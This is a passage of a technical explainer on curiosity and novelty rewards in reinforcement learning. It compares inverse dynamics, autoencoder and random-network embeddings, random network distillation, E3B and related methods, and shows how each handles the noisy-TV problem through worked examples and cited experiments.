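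A two-step inverse model requires an encoder that distinguishes doors 3 and 6, because it predicts the first of two actions from the robot's starting and ending positions. If the robot went from door 1 to door 3 in two steps, it moved forward twice, so the first action was forward. If it went from door 1 to door 6, it moved back once and stayed once, so the first action was either back or stay. If the encoder merges doors 3 and 6, all three actions are equally likely.

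With random actions, the merged encoder leaves an average of 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the first action, which is no better than guessing among three actions. An encoder that separates all six doors leaves 0.97 bits, so separating them lowers the two-step loss.

Lamb and colleagues saw the same failure on a real robot arm, which moved between positions in a three-by-three grid in front of a television, flashing lights and toy birds. They collected 14,000 images over six hours of random movement. The one-step model merged the three positions in the middle row. A classifier recovered the arm's true position from the one-step model's embedding 86.75% of the time, compared with 99.83% for a multi-step model and 20.82% for an autoencoder. Neither inverse model encoded the television.

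### Irrelevant noise that changes over time

The theory behind multi-step models starts from a split of the environment state. Efroni and colleagues describe someone walking beside a pond. The walker's position depends on the walker's actions, while the ducks swim about regardless. Write c for the part of the state that the agent's actions can affect, called endogenous, and e for the rest, called exogenous. The dynamics then factor into

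p(c', e' | c, e, a) = p(c' | c, a) p(e' | e)

The exogenous part can be very large and have its own dynamics. A duck's next position depends on its current one, so representing the duck helps an encoder predict future images. The theory also assumes that each observation reveals both c and e, so it doesn't cover environments with a hidden latch.

An inverse model does not need the ducks, and Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose the agent's actions depend on c but not on e. Then, for observations k steps apart,

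p(a | x, x') ∝ p(a | c) p(c' | c, a) p(e' | e) q(x' | c', e')

where a is the first action, the two transition probabilities now cover k steps, and q is the probability of the image given the state. The last two factors are the same for every action, so they cancel when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The best possible inverse model depends only on c and c'.

Lamb and colleagues turned this into a training method called AC-State. It draws a number of steps k at random up to a maximum K and minimises

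−log p(a_t | phi(x_t), phi(x_{t+k}), k)

AC-State selects the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among all those that reach the minimum loss. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module does not select for fewer outputs, so its encoder can retain noise. Lamb and colleagues prove that no encoder coarser than c reaches the minimum, provided that c changes deterministically, that the agent can get from any value of c to any other within D steps, and that the data cover every value of c and come from a policy that does not depend on e.

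They also used the embedding for exploration, with a count-based rule in place of prediction error. In a maze with 68 positions, next to eight other mazes with their own moving agents, the program chose positions it had rarely visited as goals and planned routes to them. It reached all 68 positions within 25,000 steps, while the same procedure with an autoencoder reached 20. (Other designers have put one-step inverse features into novelty rewards, which compare an observation with what the agent has already seen.)

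PPE, an earlier algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, runs many action sequences of the same length and trains a classifier to predict the whole sequence from the final observation. If the classifier cannot tell two sequences apart, they probably lead to the same endogenous state, so PPE discards one and extends the other by a step. The number of episodes PPE needs grows with the square of the number of endogenous states and does not depend directly on the number of exogenous states.

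PPE solved simulated combination locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, with ten actions per step and wrong actions leading to a dead end. An agent with a bonus for failing to predict a random network's outputs solved only the locks of 5 and 10 steps. An agent with one-step inverse features solved none within 500,000 episodes. Its encoder confused states even without noise, and adding noise made it only slightly worse, so its failure came mostly from merging states.

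These guarantees barely cover uncontrolled things that affect the agent. A wall fits the theory as part of c. A wandering trolley also belongs to c, because it changes where the robot can go, but then c no longer changes deterministically. PPE tolerates randomness only up to a total deviation of 1/(4SH) in the transition probabilities, for S endogenous states and H steps. With 100 states and 50 steps, the limit is 1 in 20,000, far below the randomness a wandering trolley would introduce.

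### Corrections and extensions

*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof for AC-State. The proof assumes that any two states have a common starting point from which the agent can reach either one in the same number of steps, at most D.

One of Levine and colleagues' counterexamples has four places. From a junction A, one path returns to A through B and then C, and another returns through D. The robot has a choice only at A, and it can get from anywhere to anywhere in three steps. For journeys of up to three steps, an encoder never has to tell C from D to work out which way the robot first turned. After four steps, it does, because a robot that first turned towards D is at C or A, and one that first turned towards B is at B or D. Levine and colleagues show that if a robot can get between any two places in n steps, AC-State may need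 to consider journeys of up to 2n² + n steps. For a building 30 steps across, that bound is 1,830.

A multi-step loss sometimes fails to separate two states, however many steps it covers. Lamb and colleagues illustrate the one-step failure with a ring of six states and only two actions, back and forward. Every move takes the agent from an odd-numbered state to an even-numbered one or the reverse, so it can never reach states 3 and 6 from the same starting state in the same number of steps. The loss therefore doesn't train the embedding to tell them apart.

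Levine and colleagues add a forward model over the embedding to handle such periodic environments. The forward loss separates merged states that lead to different futures. States that stay merged differ only in something like a clock, which runs the same way whatever the agent does. Opposite doors in the two-action ring are an example, since whether the door number is odd or even depends only on the starting door and the number of moves. Merging them is therefore correct by Levine and colleagues' definition, and the ring becomes a real counterexample only with the "stay" action.

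*Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) extends the setting to recorded data without action labels, and *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) uses the same split to study how models infer actions from video. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026), which adapts the multi-step loss to continuous control, is more relevant to a curious agent, since such an agent knows its own actions. The adapted method remains vulnerable to distractors that vary together with things the agent moves. The proposed remedy is to randomise the actions, so that nothing else in the environment can influence both the actions and the distractors. Ivashkov and colleagues note that none of the earlier guarantees applies to their own case, which has continuous states and actions and a one-step inverse model.

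### Effects that arrive late

Suppose the robot pulls the lever at random, its camera cannot see its arm, and the door is open exactly when the robot pulled the lever three steps earlier. The next image then shows the result of an earlier action and gives no information about the current one. A one-step inverse loss therefore does not train the embedding to encode whether the door is open, but a three-step loss does, because the door's state three steps later shows whether the robot pulled the lever.

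This fixes the encoder but may not fix the reward. During the delay, no image shows that a pull is pending, so a forward model that sees only the current embedding cannot predict what the door will do. If the robot pulls half the time, the door gives a reward of 0.25 at every step indefinitely. The door, which the robot would have ignored with the one-step encoder, becomes a noisy TV with the three-step encoder. The forward model also needs a memory of recent actions.

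The hidden pull also breaks the assumption that each observation reveals the state. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (2024) describes work by Wu and colleagues that relaxes this assumption when a known window of past observations is enough to infer c, but doesn't guarantee how much data the method needs.

### Noise that the agent sets off

A robot that can turn its camera towards the lobby screen controls whether it sees the noise, but not the noise itself. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* allows for this kind of noisy TV, which the stricter definition excludes because the robot cannot infer the screen's state while looking away. Inverse features can handle this case in principle, because the embedding has to record whether the screen is in view to identify that the camera turned, but can leave out what the screen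 shows.

A screen that the agent controls with a remote is harder to deal with. Suppose each button press brings up one of ten pictures at random, and the picture otherwise stays the same. A changed picture is then evidence of a press. The encoder processes only one image at a time, so it has to record which picture is showing so that the inverse model can detect a change by comparing the two embeddings.

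The forward model then has to predict a random draw. If the embedding has one feature per picture, equal to 1 when that picture is showing and 0 otherwise, the best forecast after a press is 0.1 for each feature. The expected squared error is 0.9, and more presses don't reduce it. The lever's reward fades to zero, so the robot ends up in the lobby, pressing the button on the remote control. A multi-step inverse loss doesn't help, because a different picture several steps later is still evidence of a press.

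## Pixels, autoencoders and random networks compared

Researchers have also computed curiosity rewards on embeddings that, unlike inverse dynamics features, do not depend on the agent's actions: raw pixels, autoencoder features, and the outputs of a network with fixed random weights. These embeddings keep information based on how things look, so a large flickering screen can affect them more than a small door does.

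### Predicting every pixel

With raw pixels, the forward model has to predict every pixel, and the reward is the sum of the squared errors. Burda and colleagues used images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 pixels. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a key of 5 by 5 pixels unexpectedly turns from black to white. A forward model that still predicts black for the whole key makes a total squared error of 25. An error of 0.06 on each of the other pixels adds up to about the same total, so a slightly blurred prediction of a familiar room earns about as much reward as the key.

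In *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), Stadie, Levine and Abbeel trained a forward model on raw frames from Atari games. The resulting bonuses were nearly equal at most time steps, so they gave the agent no reason to go anywhere in particular.

### Autoencoder features

Stadie and colleagues therefore replaced the pixels with features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. Their autoencoder had eight hidden layers, the narrowest with 128 units. They used the wider sixth layer as the embedding because it gave better scores than the narrowest layer over 20 runs of the submarine game *Seaquest*. A second, small network predicted the next embedding. The agent's bonus was the squared prediction error, divided by the largest error so far and by a number that grew in proportion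 to time. Over time, this shrinks the bonus for a flickering screen relative to the game's points, but it also shrinks the bonus for finding a new room.

An autoencoder keeps whatever helps most to rebuild the image. For a linear autoencoder with k features, that means the k directions in which the images vary most. Suppose the office robot's screen shows static, with 100 independent pixels of variance 1, and the door fills 16 pixels that all switch between 0 and 1 together. If the door is open in half the images, its variance along their shared direction is 16 × 0.25 = 4. The static has a variance of only 1 in any direction, so an autoencoder with one feature keeps the door and drops the static. If the whole screen flashes on and off at random instead, its 100 pixels vary together with a variance of 25, and the autoencoder keeps the screen and drops the door.

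The result also depends on which images the autoencoder learns from. If the door is open in only 1% of them, its variance is about 0.16, which is less than that of a single pixel of static. The door has to be open in about 7% of the images before its variance is greater. An autoencoder that learns only from the robot's early, aimless wandering may therefore discard the door, which the robot should investigate.

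Stadie and colleagues trained one autoencoder in advance on 250,000 frames of random play and left it fixed, and they kept retraining another on the agent's recent experience. Over 14 games, the retrained version scored higher in seven and the fixed version in six, and neither scored a point in *Montezuma's Revenge*. With only three trials per game, these results do not favour either version.

They reported that agents learned faster with the bonus than with any of three simpler exploration methods in seven of the 14 games. Their table of learning speeds shows six wins and a tie in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where every method scored zero. They also tested the bonus with two autoencoders in each game, which gave it two chances to win.

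In *Q\*bert*, both versions lowered the score, from 4,649 to about 3,300. The game's background changes colour after the first level. Stadie and colleagues explain that the forward model could not adapt quickly to such a large change, so almost every state earned a similar bonus. Encoding the background colour helps an autoencoder reconstruct images because the background covers so many pixels.

A variational autoencoder outputs a mean and a variance for each feature, and a second network rebuilds the image from a random draw from that distribution. Training also penalises distributions that stray from a standard normal one, so a feature has to improve the rebuilt image enough to justify the penalty. Burda and colleagues used the means as the embedding. It can still represent a flashing screen, for the same reason as an ordinary autoencoder. (Some world models also learn by reconstruction,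 but with a memory of earlier observations.)

### A network that never learns

For a random embedding, the designer gives a network random initial weights and leaves them alone. Nothing in training favours the door over the flicker, but in the simplest case the embedding preserves how far apart images are. If the network is linear, with k outputs and independent normal weights of mean zero and variance 1/k, then for any two images x and y

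E[ ||phi(x) − phi(y)||² ] = ||x − y||²

where the average is over the random weights. With 512 outputs, the number Burda and colleagues used, the squared distance has a standard deviation of only about 6% of this average. In the earlier example with a screen in one room and a lever in the other, a random linear embedding therefore gives about the same average rewards as raw pixels, and the robot would stay in front of the screen.

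Real random encoders have nonlinear layers, so the equation holds only roughly for them. It still casts doubt on one explanation for why they do better than pixels. Burda and colleagues suggest that pixel errors "may be dominated by small irrelevant details", but a random linear network would preserve those details too. Their other explanation, that a good forward model is hard to learn in pixel space, fits better, since 512 numbers are easier to predict than a whole image. Their pixel agents also used a different kind of forward model, with layers designed to generate images, so the comparison varied more than the embedding.

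### The feature-space study of 2018

Burda and colleagues tested curiosity in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a version of *Pong* in which curious agents controlled both paddles, a juggling task, a four-legged walking robot, and two mazes. In the main experiments, the agents received only the curiosity reward. They also received no signal that an episode had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent that earns one point for every step it stays alive will get a high score without any curiosity. Without the signal, losing a life returned the agent to the opening scene, which earned it little reward because it could already predict that scene, so it learned to avoid dying.

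Burda and colleagues compared all four embeddings on eight Atari games and *Super Mario Bros.*, usually with three runs each. Pixels did badly in all nine games. Variational autoencoder features were somewhat unstable and did no better than random features or inverse dynamics features, so the team used only those two for the remaining tests.

Across the 48 Atari games, agents with inverse dynamics features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Inverse dynamics features beat random features in 55% of games, or about 26 of the 48. If each game were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about two times in three, so the study gives no real evidence that either embedding was better across Atari games. It does show that learning the features brought little benefit there. Burda and colleagues suggest that the games are visually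 simple enough for random features to preserve the necessary information, and that a fixed embedding makes the forward model easier to train.

The difference between random features and inverse dynamics features was bigger when agents moved between levels of *Super Mario Bros.* The agents first explored Level 1-1 and then continued in a new level, still with only the curiosity reward. On Level 1-2, which has similar colours, both kinds of agent benefited strongly from their earlier training. On Level 1-3, which has a night-time colour scheme, agents with inverse dynamics features benefited less, and agents with random features did not benefit at all.

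The colour of the sky does not help identify the agent's last action, so inverse dynamics training can produce an encoder that largely ignores it. A random network has no such training, and a change of background alters much of its input. The failure resembles the one in *Q\*bert*, where the encoder had learned to rebuild images. However, the evidence comes from a single pair of levels, and the policy network also received the pixels directly, so the colour change affected more than the reward. Burda and colleagues call for tests on many more levels.

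### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues put a noisy TV in the nine-room maze, where the agent also received the point for reaching the last room. An extra action switched the TV to a random channel. The TV drastically slowed learning with both random features and inverse dynamics features, although some agents reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

Either embedding was unlikely to filter out this television. Random features do not filter out anything in particular, and inverse dynamics training favoured keeping the channel because the agent's actions changed it, as with the office robot's remote control. The experiment therefore confirms that a curious agent can get stuck on noise it sets off, but it does not test whether inverse dynamics features protect the agent from noise it does not control.

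### Why game score is a weak measure of exploration

Burda and colleagues judged most agents by their game scores, which the agents never received as a reward. They warned that the score was only a proxy for exploration. In *Breakout*, hitting bricks earns points and also makes new, less predictable patterns. Game designers often reward players for reaching new places, which may explain why curiosity did so well.

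In *Pong*, the agent learned to prolong rallies, and its score stopped rising while its games grew longer. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies lasted so long that the game's emulator malfunctioned and began cycling through background colours. In *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could score less than an agent acting at random.

An agent can also score well for the wrong reason, by seeking out unpredictable observations. OpenAI's *reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes an agent that became better at *Bowling* than agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score, possibly because the scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike. If so, the flashing attracted the agent much as a noisy TV would, and this improved its play because the flashing followed strikes.

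Scores also depend on the learning algorithm. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues added several exploration bonuses to the same algorithm, Rainbow, and trained each agent on 200 million frames. In five of six games known to be hard to explore, agents with bonuses did no better than one that explored only by sometimes taking a random action. A method's rank in *Montezuma's Revenge* also did not predict its rank in the other hard games. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that better learning algorithms, not better exploration, may explain much of the earlier progress.

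A more direct measure is how much of the environment the agent visits. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) recorded the positions and observations each agent covered in small grid worlds, as well as its score.

### Random network distillation

Random features can also produce a reward without a forward model. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a method that uses two networks. The target network is a fixed random embedding, phi. The predictor network, g, receives the observation the agent has just reached and learns to reproduce the target's output for that same observation. The reward is the remaining error:

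r = ||g(x') − phi(x')||²

Prediction-error curiosity would use f(x, a) in place of g(x'). The forward model f has to predict x' from x and a, while the predictor g receives x' as its input. Given x', phi(x') has only one possible value, so the outcome variance is zero and the expected reward contains only the model error.

The robot's remote control brings up one of ten pictures at random. A forward model can't predict which one will appear, so its error never fades. With distillation, the predictor instead learns the target network's output for each picture. Once it has learned all ten, another press gives the robot almost no reward, even though the next picture is still unpredictable.

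The drawback is that the reward now measures novelty instead of surprise. Once the open door and the closed door are both familiar sights, the robot gets no reward when the door opens by itself or when it finds out that the lever works the other way round.

Burda and colleagues first tried the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples rose. They concluded that ordinary training does not make the predictor match the target so closely that unfamiliar images stop earning a reward.

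Their main comparison kept the random embedding and the rest of the agent the same and changed only the prediction problem. One agent earned the distillation reward and another earned a forward model's error in predicting the same kind of random features. All the agents, including a third with no bonus, also received the game's points. The average final scores were:

| Game | No bonus | Forward-model error | Distillation |
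|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |

Distillation had a large advantage over forward-model error in only two of the six games, and the agents' behaviour in *Montezuma's Revenge* helps to explain that advantage. The emulator sometimes repeated the previous action in place of the new one, a common way to stop agents memorising a sequence of moves. Near the boundary between two rooms, the forward model could not predict whether one more step would take the agent across. The agent went back and forth between the rooms, which kept the model's prediction error high. Distillation gave no lasting reward for this because both rooms were already familiar. The earlier feature-space study had not reported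 this problem in its games.

Scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* vary widely between runs because an early choice, such as going left or right, can decide the result. Room counts provide some independent evidence. Distillation agents that received no points as reward consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21.

Once an agent trained with this method had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping over a moving skull or passing between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

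### Endless new images

OpenAI's claim that these design choices made distillation "immune to the noisy-TV problem" is right about a television with ten pictures, but not about one showing static. A screen of 100 black or white pixels has about 10^30 possible frames, so the robot will almost never see the same one twice. The target's output for each new frame may be unlike any output the predictor has learned.

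The predictor could learn a rule that works for all static, but such a rule can remove too much of the reward. If the target and the predictor are both linear, the predictor can match the target's weights for all 100 pixels exactly after 100 sufficiently different frames. Then nothing shown in those pixels produces a reward, whether it is static or a room the robot has never entered. A nonlinear target prevents this, but it can also let new static keep producing a reward.

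Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, give a formula for this trade-off. They use a target with an adjustable bandwidth, α, the distance over which different images have similar target outputs. For two images of the same place that differ only by independent noise in q pixels, each with variance σ², the average similarity of the target outputs is

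(1 + 2σ²/α²)^(−q/2)

A value near 1 means that a predictor that has learned one output has almost learned the other, and a value near 0 means that it must learn the other from scratch. For 100 noise pixels of variance one, the similarity at α = 2 is less than two in a billion, so each frame of static is effectively new. At α = 31 it is 0.90, and static soon becomes familiar. But if the door is a single pixel that changes from 0 to 1, the target outputs for the open and closed door have a similarity of 0.9995 at α = 31, so opening the door produces very little novelty either.

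Jeong and colleagues propose a large bandwidth for the noise and a small one for everything relevant. This would solve the problem if the designer can already distinguish the noise from what is relevant.

### Random features as a baseline

In 2023, *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* described random network distillation as the most popular exploration algorithm, but noted that nobody knew how fast its reward should fall with repeated visits. Jeong and colleagues still called it a standard component in 2026. Researchers also use it to penalise unfamiliar actions when an agent must learn from a fixed set of recorded data.

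Much recent work tries to fix flaws in the reward. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the reward responds to large changes in the image but barely to small ones, and that it depends on how the designer initialises the target. Jeong and colleagues found that the reward can also be too low in places the agent has never been. They trained a predictor on points arranged in a ring, and the error was low in the empty middle as well as on the ring. This conflicts with the optimistic conclusion from the digit experiment. They explain that the target and predictor usually have the same architecture, so the ways the target varies tend to be easy for the predictor to extrapolate.

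The replacement target consists of random cosine waves whose frequencies the designer can control. On four Atari games and four robot-arm tasks, with five runs each, agents using this target generally learned faster than those using ordinary distillation and finished with the best or a competitive score. Its bandwidth was adjusted for each task, which makes it less simple than a network with random weights.

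Other proposals keep the randomness but change how the agent uses it. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) samples the target's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) calls ordinary distillation "already a strong exploration method" and replaces its single random network with a distribution of random networks. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the bonus as an information gain over 1,024 fixed random features. Over 32 runs, agents with this bonus outperformed agents with no bonus.

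Frozen random encoders are still used for comparison. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) includes one that reduces 310 features to 50 and rewards the agent for being far from recent experience in that space. In *ARM-FM* (2025), however, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which uses inverse dynamics features, consistently outperformed random network distillation on tasks where an agent has to find a key and open a door. These tasks take place in simple grid worlds, so visual complexity is unlikely to be the reason. The two methods also predict different things, so the result doesn't show which embedding is better. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) found that both methods, and an autoencoder-based reward, could slow learning when the task itself gives frequent rewards.

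A designer could also freeze an encoder pretrained on other images. Jeong and colleagues think this is useful when the agent should ignore the same differences the encoder ignores. A random network needs no such data, but if a pretrained encoder has learned that the colour of the sky rarely matters, a curious agent can benefit from that without its reward changing during training.

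## Novelty rewards: which differences count as new

With a novelty reward, the embedding determines which observations count as the same place. Suppose the office robot earns a reward the first time it encounters each combination of features. If the floor plan has 200 squares and the features record only the robot's square, the robot can earn at most 200 rewards, none of them for opening the door. Adding the door bit raises the maximum to 400. Adding the minute of the day from a lobby clock raises it to 576,000, and the robot can then earn a reward every minute by standing still in front of the clock.

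Other novelty rewards measure how far a new observation is from remembered ones. Suppose the features are the robot's position in metres along a corridor and the door bit, and its memory holds the two ends of a 10-metre corridor with the door closed. The middle of the corridor with the door closed is at distance 5 from the nearest remembered observation, and the end of the corridor with the door open is at distance 1, so walking to the middle counts as five times as new as opening the door. If position is in kilometres instead, the distances are 0.005 and 1, and opening the door counts as 200 times as new as walking to the middle.

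### Counting different parts of the same game

Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, compared several choices of features in MiniHack, a set of small dungeon tasks based on the game *NetHack*. MiniHack generates a new dungeon for every episode. Each observation contains a map made of symbols, a text message such as "the wall is solid rock", and statistics that include the agent's position, its health and a time counter.

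Their test used NovelD, a method that rewards the agent for stepping from familiar to unfamiliar territory:

r = max(b(x') − α b(x), 0) × 1[N_e(phi(x')) = 1]

Here b is the error from random network distillation, and α is a constant. N_e counts how often the features phi(x') have appeared in the current episode. The last factor is 1 the first time they appear and 0 afterwards. Henaff and colleagues varied the features that N_e counts and ran each version five times.

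Counting whole observations failed because the time counter made almost every observation unique. The last factor was therefore almost always 1 and no longer discouraged the agent from revisiting places. This version failed on 14 of the 16 tasks in the full study.

Counting positions solved the MultiRoom task, in which the agent has to cross a series of rooms. But it failed on Freeze, where the agent has to pick up and use a magical object. Picking up a wand and choosing the command to zap it don't change the agent's position, so the agent got no novelty reward for either.

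An agent rewarded by message counts solved Freeze but failed on MultiRoom. Each step needed to use a wand brings up a new message, first that a wand is on the floor, then that the agent has it, and then a prompt for what to zap. Walking through empty rooms brings up almost no messages, except when the agent bumps into a wall. Opening a door does produce a message, and Henaff and colleagues found that starting with the doors already open could make the message-based agent fail completely.

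Counting the symbolic map had a less obvious flaw. The map shows whether each door is open, so once the agent opens a door, every square it has already visited produces a new map, and the agent can earn rewards by walking over the same squares again. This version succeeded in a six-room task with lava when the doors started open, but failed when they started closed.

The position version, like the counter of floor-plan squares, depends on its designer's judgement about what matters. An agent that counts messages relies instead on the judgement of the game's writers, who wrote messages for events they thought a player should notice.

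### An ellipse in place of a count

Henaff and colleagues wanted a method that would work on both kinds of task without anyone choosing the features by hand. Their method, E3B, replaces the count with

b(x_t) = phi(x_t)^T C^−1 phi(x_t)

C = λI + Σ_{i<t} phi(x_i) phi(x_i)^T

The sum runs over the earlier observations in the same episode, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number, 0.1 in the MiniHack experiments. The matrix C describes how far the earlier embeddings extend in each direction of feature space. One can picture an ellipse fitted around those embeddings, with the bonus growing the further a new embedding lies outside it.

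The bonus reduces to a count when the features are one-hot, meaning that each place has its own feature, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the robot has visited the lobby three times and the corridor never. The lobby's embedding is (1, 0) and the corridor's is (0, 1), so

C = diag(3.1, 0.1) and C^−1 = diag(0.32, 10)

Another visit to the lobby earns 1/3.1, or about 0.32, and a first visit to the corridor earns 1/0.1 = 10. The bonus after N visits is 1/(N + λ), which is close to 1/N after the first visit. Unlike a count, the formula also covers places that are partly alike. A doorway with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) shares features with both places and earns about 6.5.

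This bonus depends less on units than an ordinary distance does. If doubling the features gives the lobby the embedding (2, 0), a fourth visit earns 4/12.1, about 0.33, almost the same as before. If λ is negligible, multiplying the embeddings by any invertible matrix leaves the bonus unchanged, because the matrix also enters C and cancels out. So switching from metres to kilometres would have little effect once the robot had moved around enough.

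The elliptical bonus still responds to noise in the embedding. Suppose the embedding copies 100 independent screen pixels, each with mean zero and variance one. After 50 frames of static, the next frame has about half its squared length in directions that no earlier frame covered, which gives a bonus of about 500. After 200 frames, the earlier frames cover every direction and the average bonus is about 1. After 1,000, it is about 0.11. The bonus for static therefore fades, as it did for the linear predictor in random network distillation, but the memory resets with each episode, so the robot can earn a large bonus from the screen again.

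The novelty reward depends on the encoder as well as the formula. E3B uses inverse dynamics features, which are learned by predicting the agent's actions. They are unlikely to encode a time counter that advances whatever the agent does, because it gives little help in predicting those actions.

Over the 16 MiniHack tasks, E3B beat all the other methods by a clear margin on three summary measures. It did well on both the nine navigation tasks and the seven skill tasks, while counting positions did very well on the navigation tasks but failed all the skill tasks. In VizDoom, E3B and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module both solved the two sparse-reward tasks. In Habitat, a simulator of real indoor spaces, agents trained only on intrinsic rewards and then explored unseen buildings. The E3B agent saw significantly more of the floor area than agents trained with three other rewards, though each method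 had only three runs.

Replacing the inverse dynamics encoder with a fixed random network made E3B significantly worse on MiniHack, but in the Atari experiments of Burda and colleagues, random features did about as well as inverse dynamics features. The studies used different types of reward and different observations, and a fixed random network can't learn to give a time counter less weight. Using the policy network's features, or never resetting the memory, also made E3B significantly worse.

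The tests of E3B on the skill tasks relied on some task-specific knowledge, which qualifies the claim that it needs none. The tasks originally offered 78 actions, many of them useless for the task. For example, trying to pay when there is no shopkeeper only brings up a new message. With message counting, NovelD learned to try one such action after another. E3B behaved similarly, probably because its encoder keeps the messages, which help to identify the action just as the remote control's pictures did. Henaff and colleagues removed the useless actions for every method, which required knowing which actions were useful.

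### Successive steps, stored memories and near neighbours

RIDE, an earlier method, also uses inverse dynamics features, but it rewards change from one step to the next:

r = ||phi(x') − phi(x)|| / √N_e(x')

Without the count in the denominator, a robot could earn this reward indefinitely by opening and closing a door. If each change moves the embedding by 1, then 200 changes earn 200. With the count, the same 200 changes earn about 37, because the robot arrives at each of the two views 100 times. But N_e counts whole observations, so a visible clock that makes every observation different keeps the count at 1 and restores the full 200, even if the embedding in the numerator ignores the clock.

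The count was essential. When Henaff and colleagues removed it from RIDE, NovelD and a third method, all three failed on one of the simple grid worlds where researchers had previously tested them, and failed or learned much more slowly on others. The team also replaced RIDE's count of whole observations with a count of positions or messages. On two MiniHack tasks, none of those runs earned any reward, so better features for the count were not enough on their own.

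Never Give Up stores the embeddings of the current episode's observations in a memory and compares each new one with its nearest neighbours there. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, its reward within an episode is

r = 1 / √(Σ_i K(phi(x), phi_i))

The sum covers the nearest stored embeddings. K is a similarity that equals 1 for an identical embedding and falls towards zero with distance. If N stored embeddings are identical to the current one and no others are close, the reward is 1/√N, so this too is a softened count. The method measures distance relative to a running average of the distances to neighbours, so rescaling all embeddings by the same factor does not change the reward. The embedding is again trained by inverse dynamics. A separate factor from random network distillation raises the reward for observations that are new over the agent's whole lifetime.

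*Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports that a re-implementation of Never Give Up earned no points in *Montezuma's Revenge* over 50 million steps. This is weak evidence against the method, since no official code was available and training was too slow to run longer.

Nearest-neighbour entropy rewards aim to spread the agent's observations evenly over feature space. If the k-th nearest of n stored embeddings is at distance R, the density of embeddings around the new one is roughly k/n divided by the volume of a ball of radius R. In d dimensions that volume grows as R^d, so the surprisal of arriving there is

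−log density ≈ d log R + constant

The average surprisal is the entropy, and an agent can raise it by moving to places where R is large. Some versions measure R in the features of a fixed random network, and others use those of a learned encoder. The agent is therefore rewarded for spreading out evenly across the embedding rather than across the building. In raw pixels, two frames of the 100-pixel static are about 14 apart, while an open and a closed door differ by 1, so an agent that measured R in pixels would spend its time seeking out different frames of static.

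| Method | What earns more reward | Embedding | Effect of doubling every feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | A large change since the last step | Inverse dynamics; whole observations for the count | Reward doubles |
| Never Give Up | Few similar memories in this episode | Inverse dynamics | None |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy | A distant k-th neighbour | Random or learned | Adds a constant |
| E3B | A direction seldom seen in this episode | Inverse dynamics | Small, once the direction is familiar |

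Stretching only one feature changes which observations are close together in the first three methods. In E3B the stretch largely cancels out, but the drawback is that, as with batch normalisation, a small change in a sensor whose readings barely vary can earn a large bonus.

### Distances defined by behaviour

Another approach defines distance by what can happen next. In a bisimulation metric, two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are themselves close:

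d(s_i, s_j) = |r_i − r_j| + γ W(P_i, P_j)

Here r_i is the expected reward in state s_i under the current policy, P_i is the distribution of the next state, and γ is a discount factor. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn P_i into P_j, measured by d itself. When each state has only one possible successor, W is the distance between the two successors.

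Suppose one turning in the office leads to a delivery worth one point after ten steps, and another leads to nothing. With γ = 0.9, the distance between them is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Two views of the same turning that differ only in the leaves outside the window have a distance of zero, because the leaves affect neither the robot's rewards nor its movements.

This filters out the leaves by assuming that there are rewards to compare. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, cite a bound on the largest possible distance. With the weights used above, it is

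max d ≤ max |r_i − r_j| / (1 − γ)

If the robot has never delivered a parcel, every reward it has seen is zero, so every distance under the metric is zero too. An encoder trained to match these distances would map the whole building to one point. The metric therefore fails before an agent has found any reward, which is when the agent most needs curiosity.

Liang and colleagues replace the observed rewards with random draws from a predicted reward distribution whose variance never reaches zero. Two draws usually differ even when both true rewards are zero, so the distances do not collapse to zero. But this randomness doesn't show which differences between states matter, so useful distances have to come from differences in what the predictor has learned. If the predicted rewards have the same mean and standard deviation σ everywhere, the expected difference between two draws is about 1.13σ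 for every pair of states, and the lobby is on average as far from the room behind the door as from another view of the lobby.

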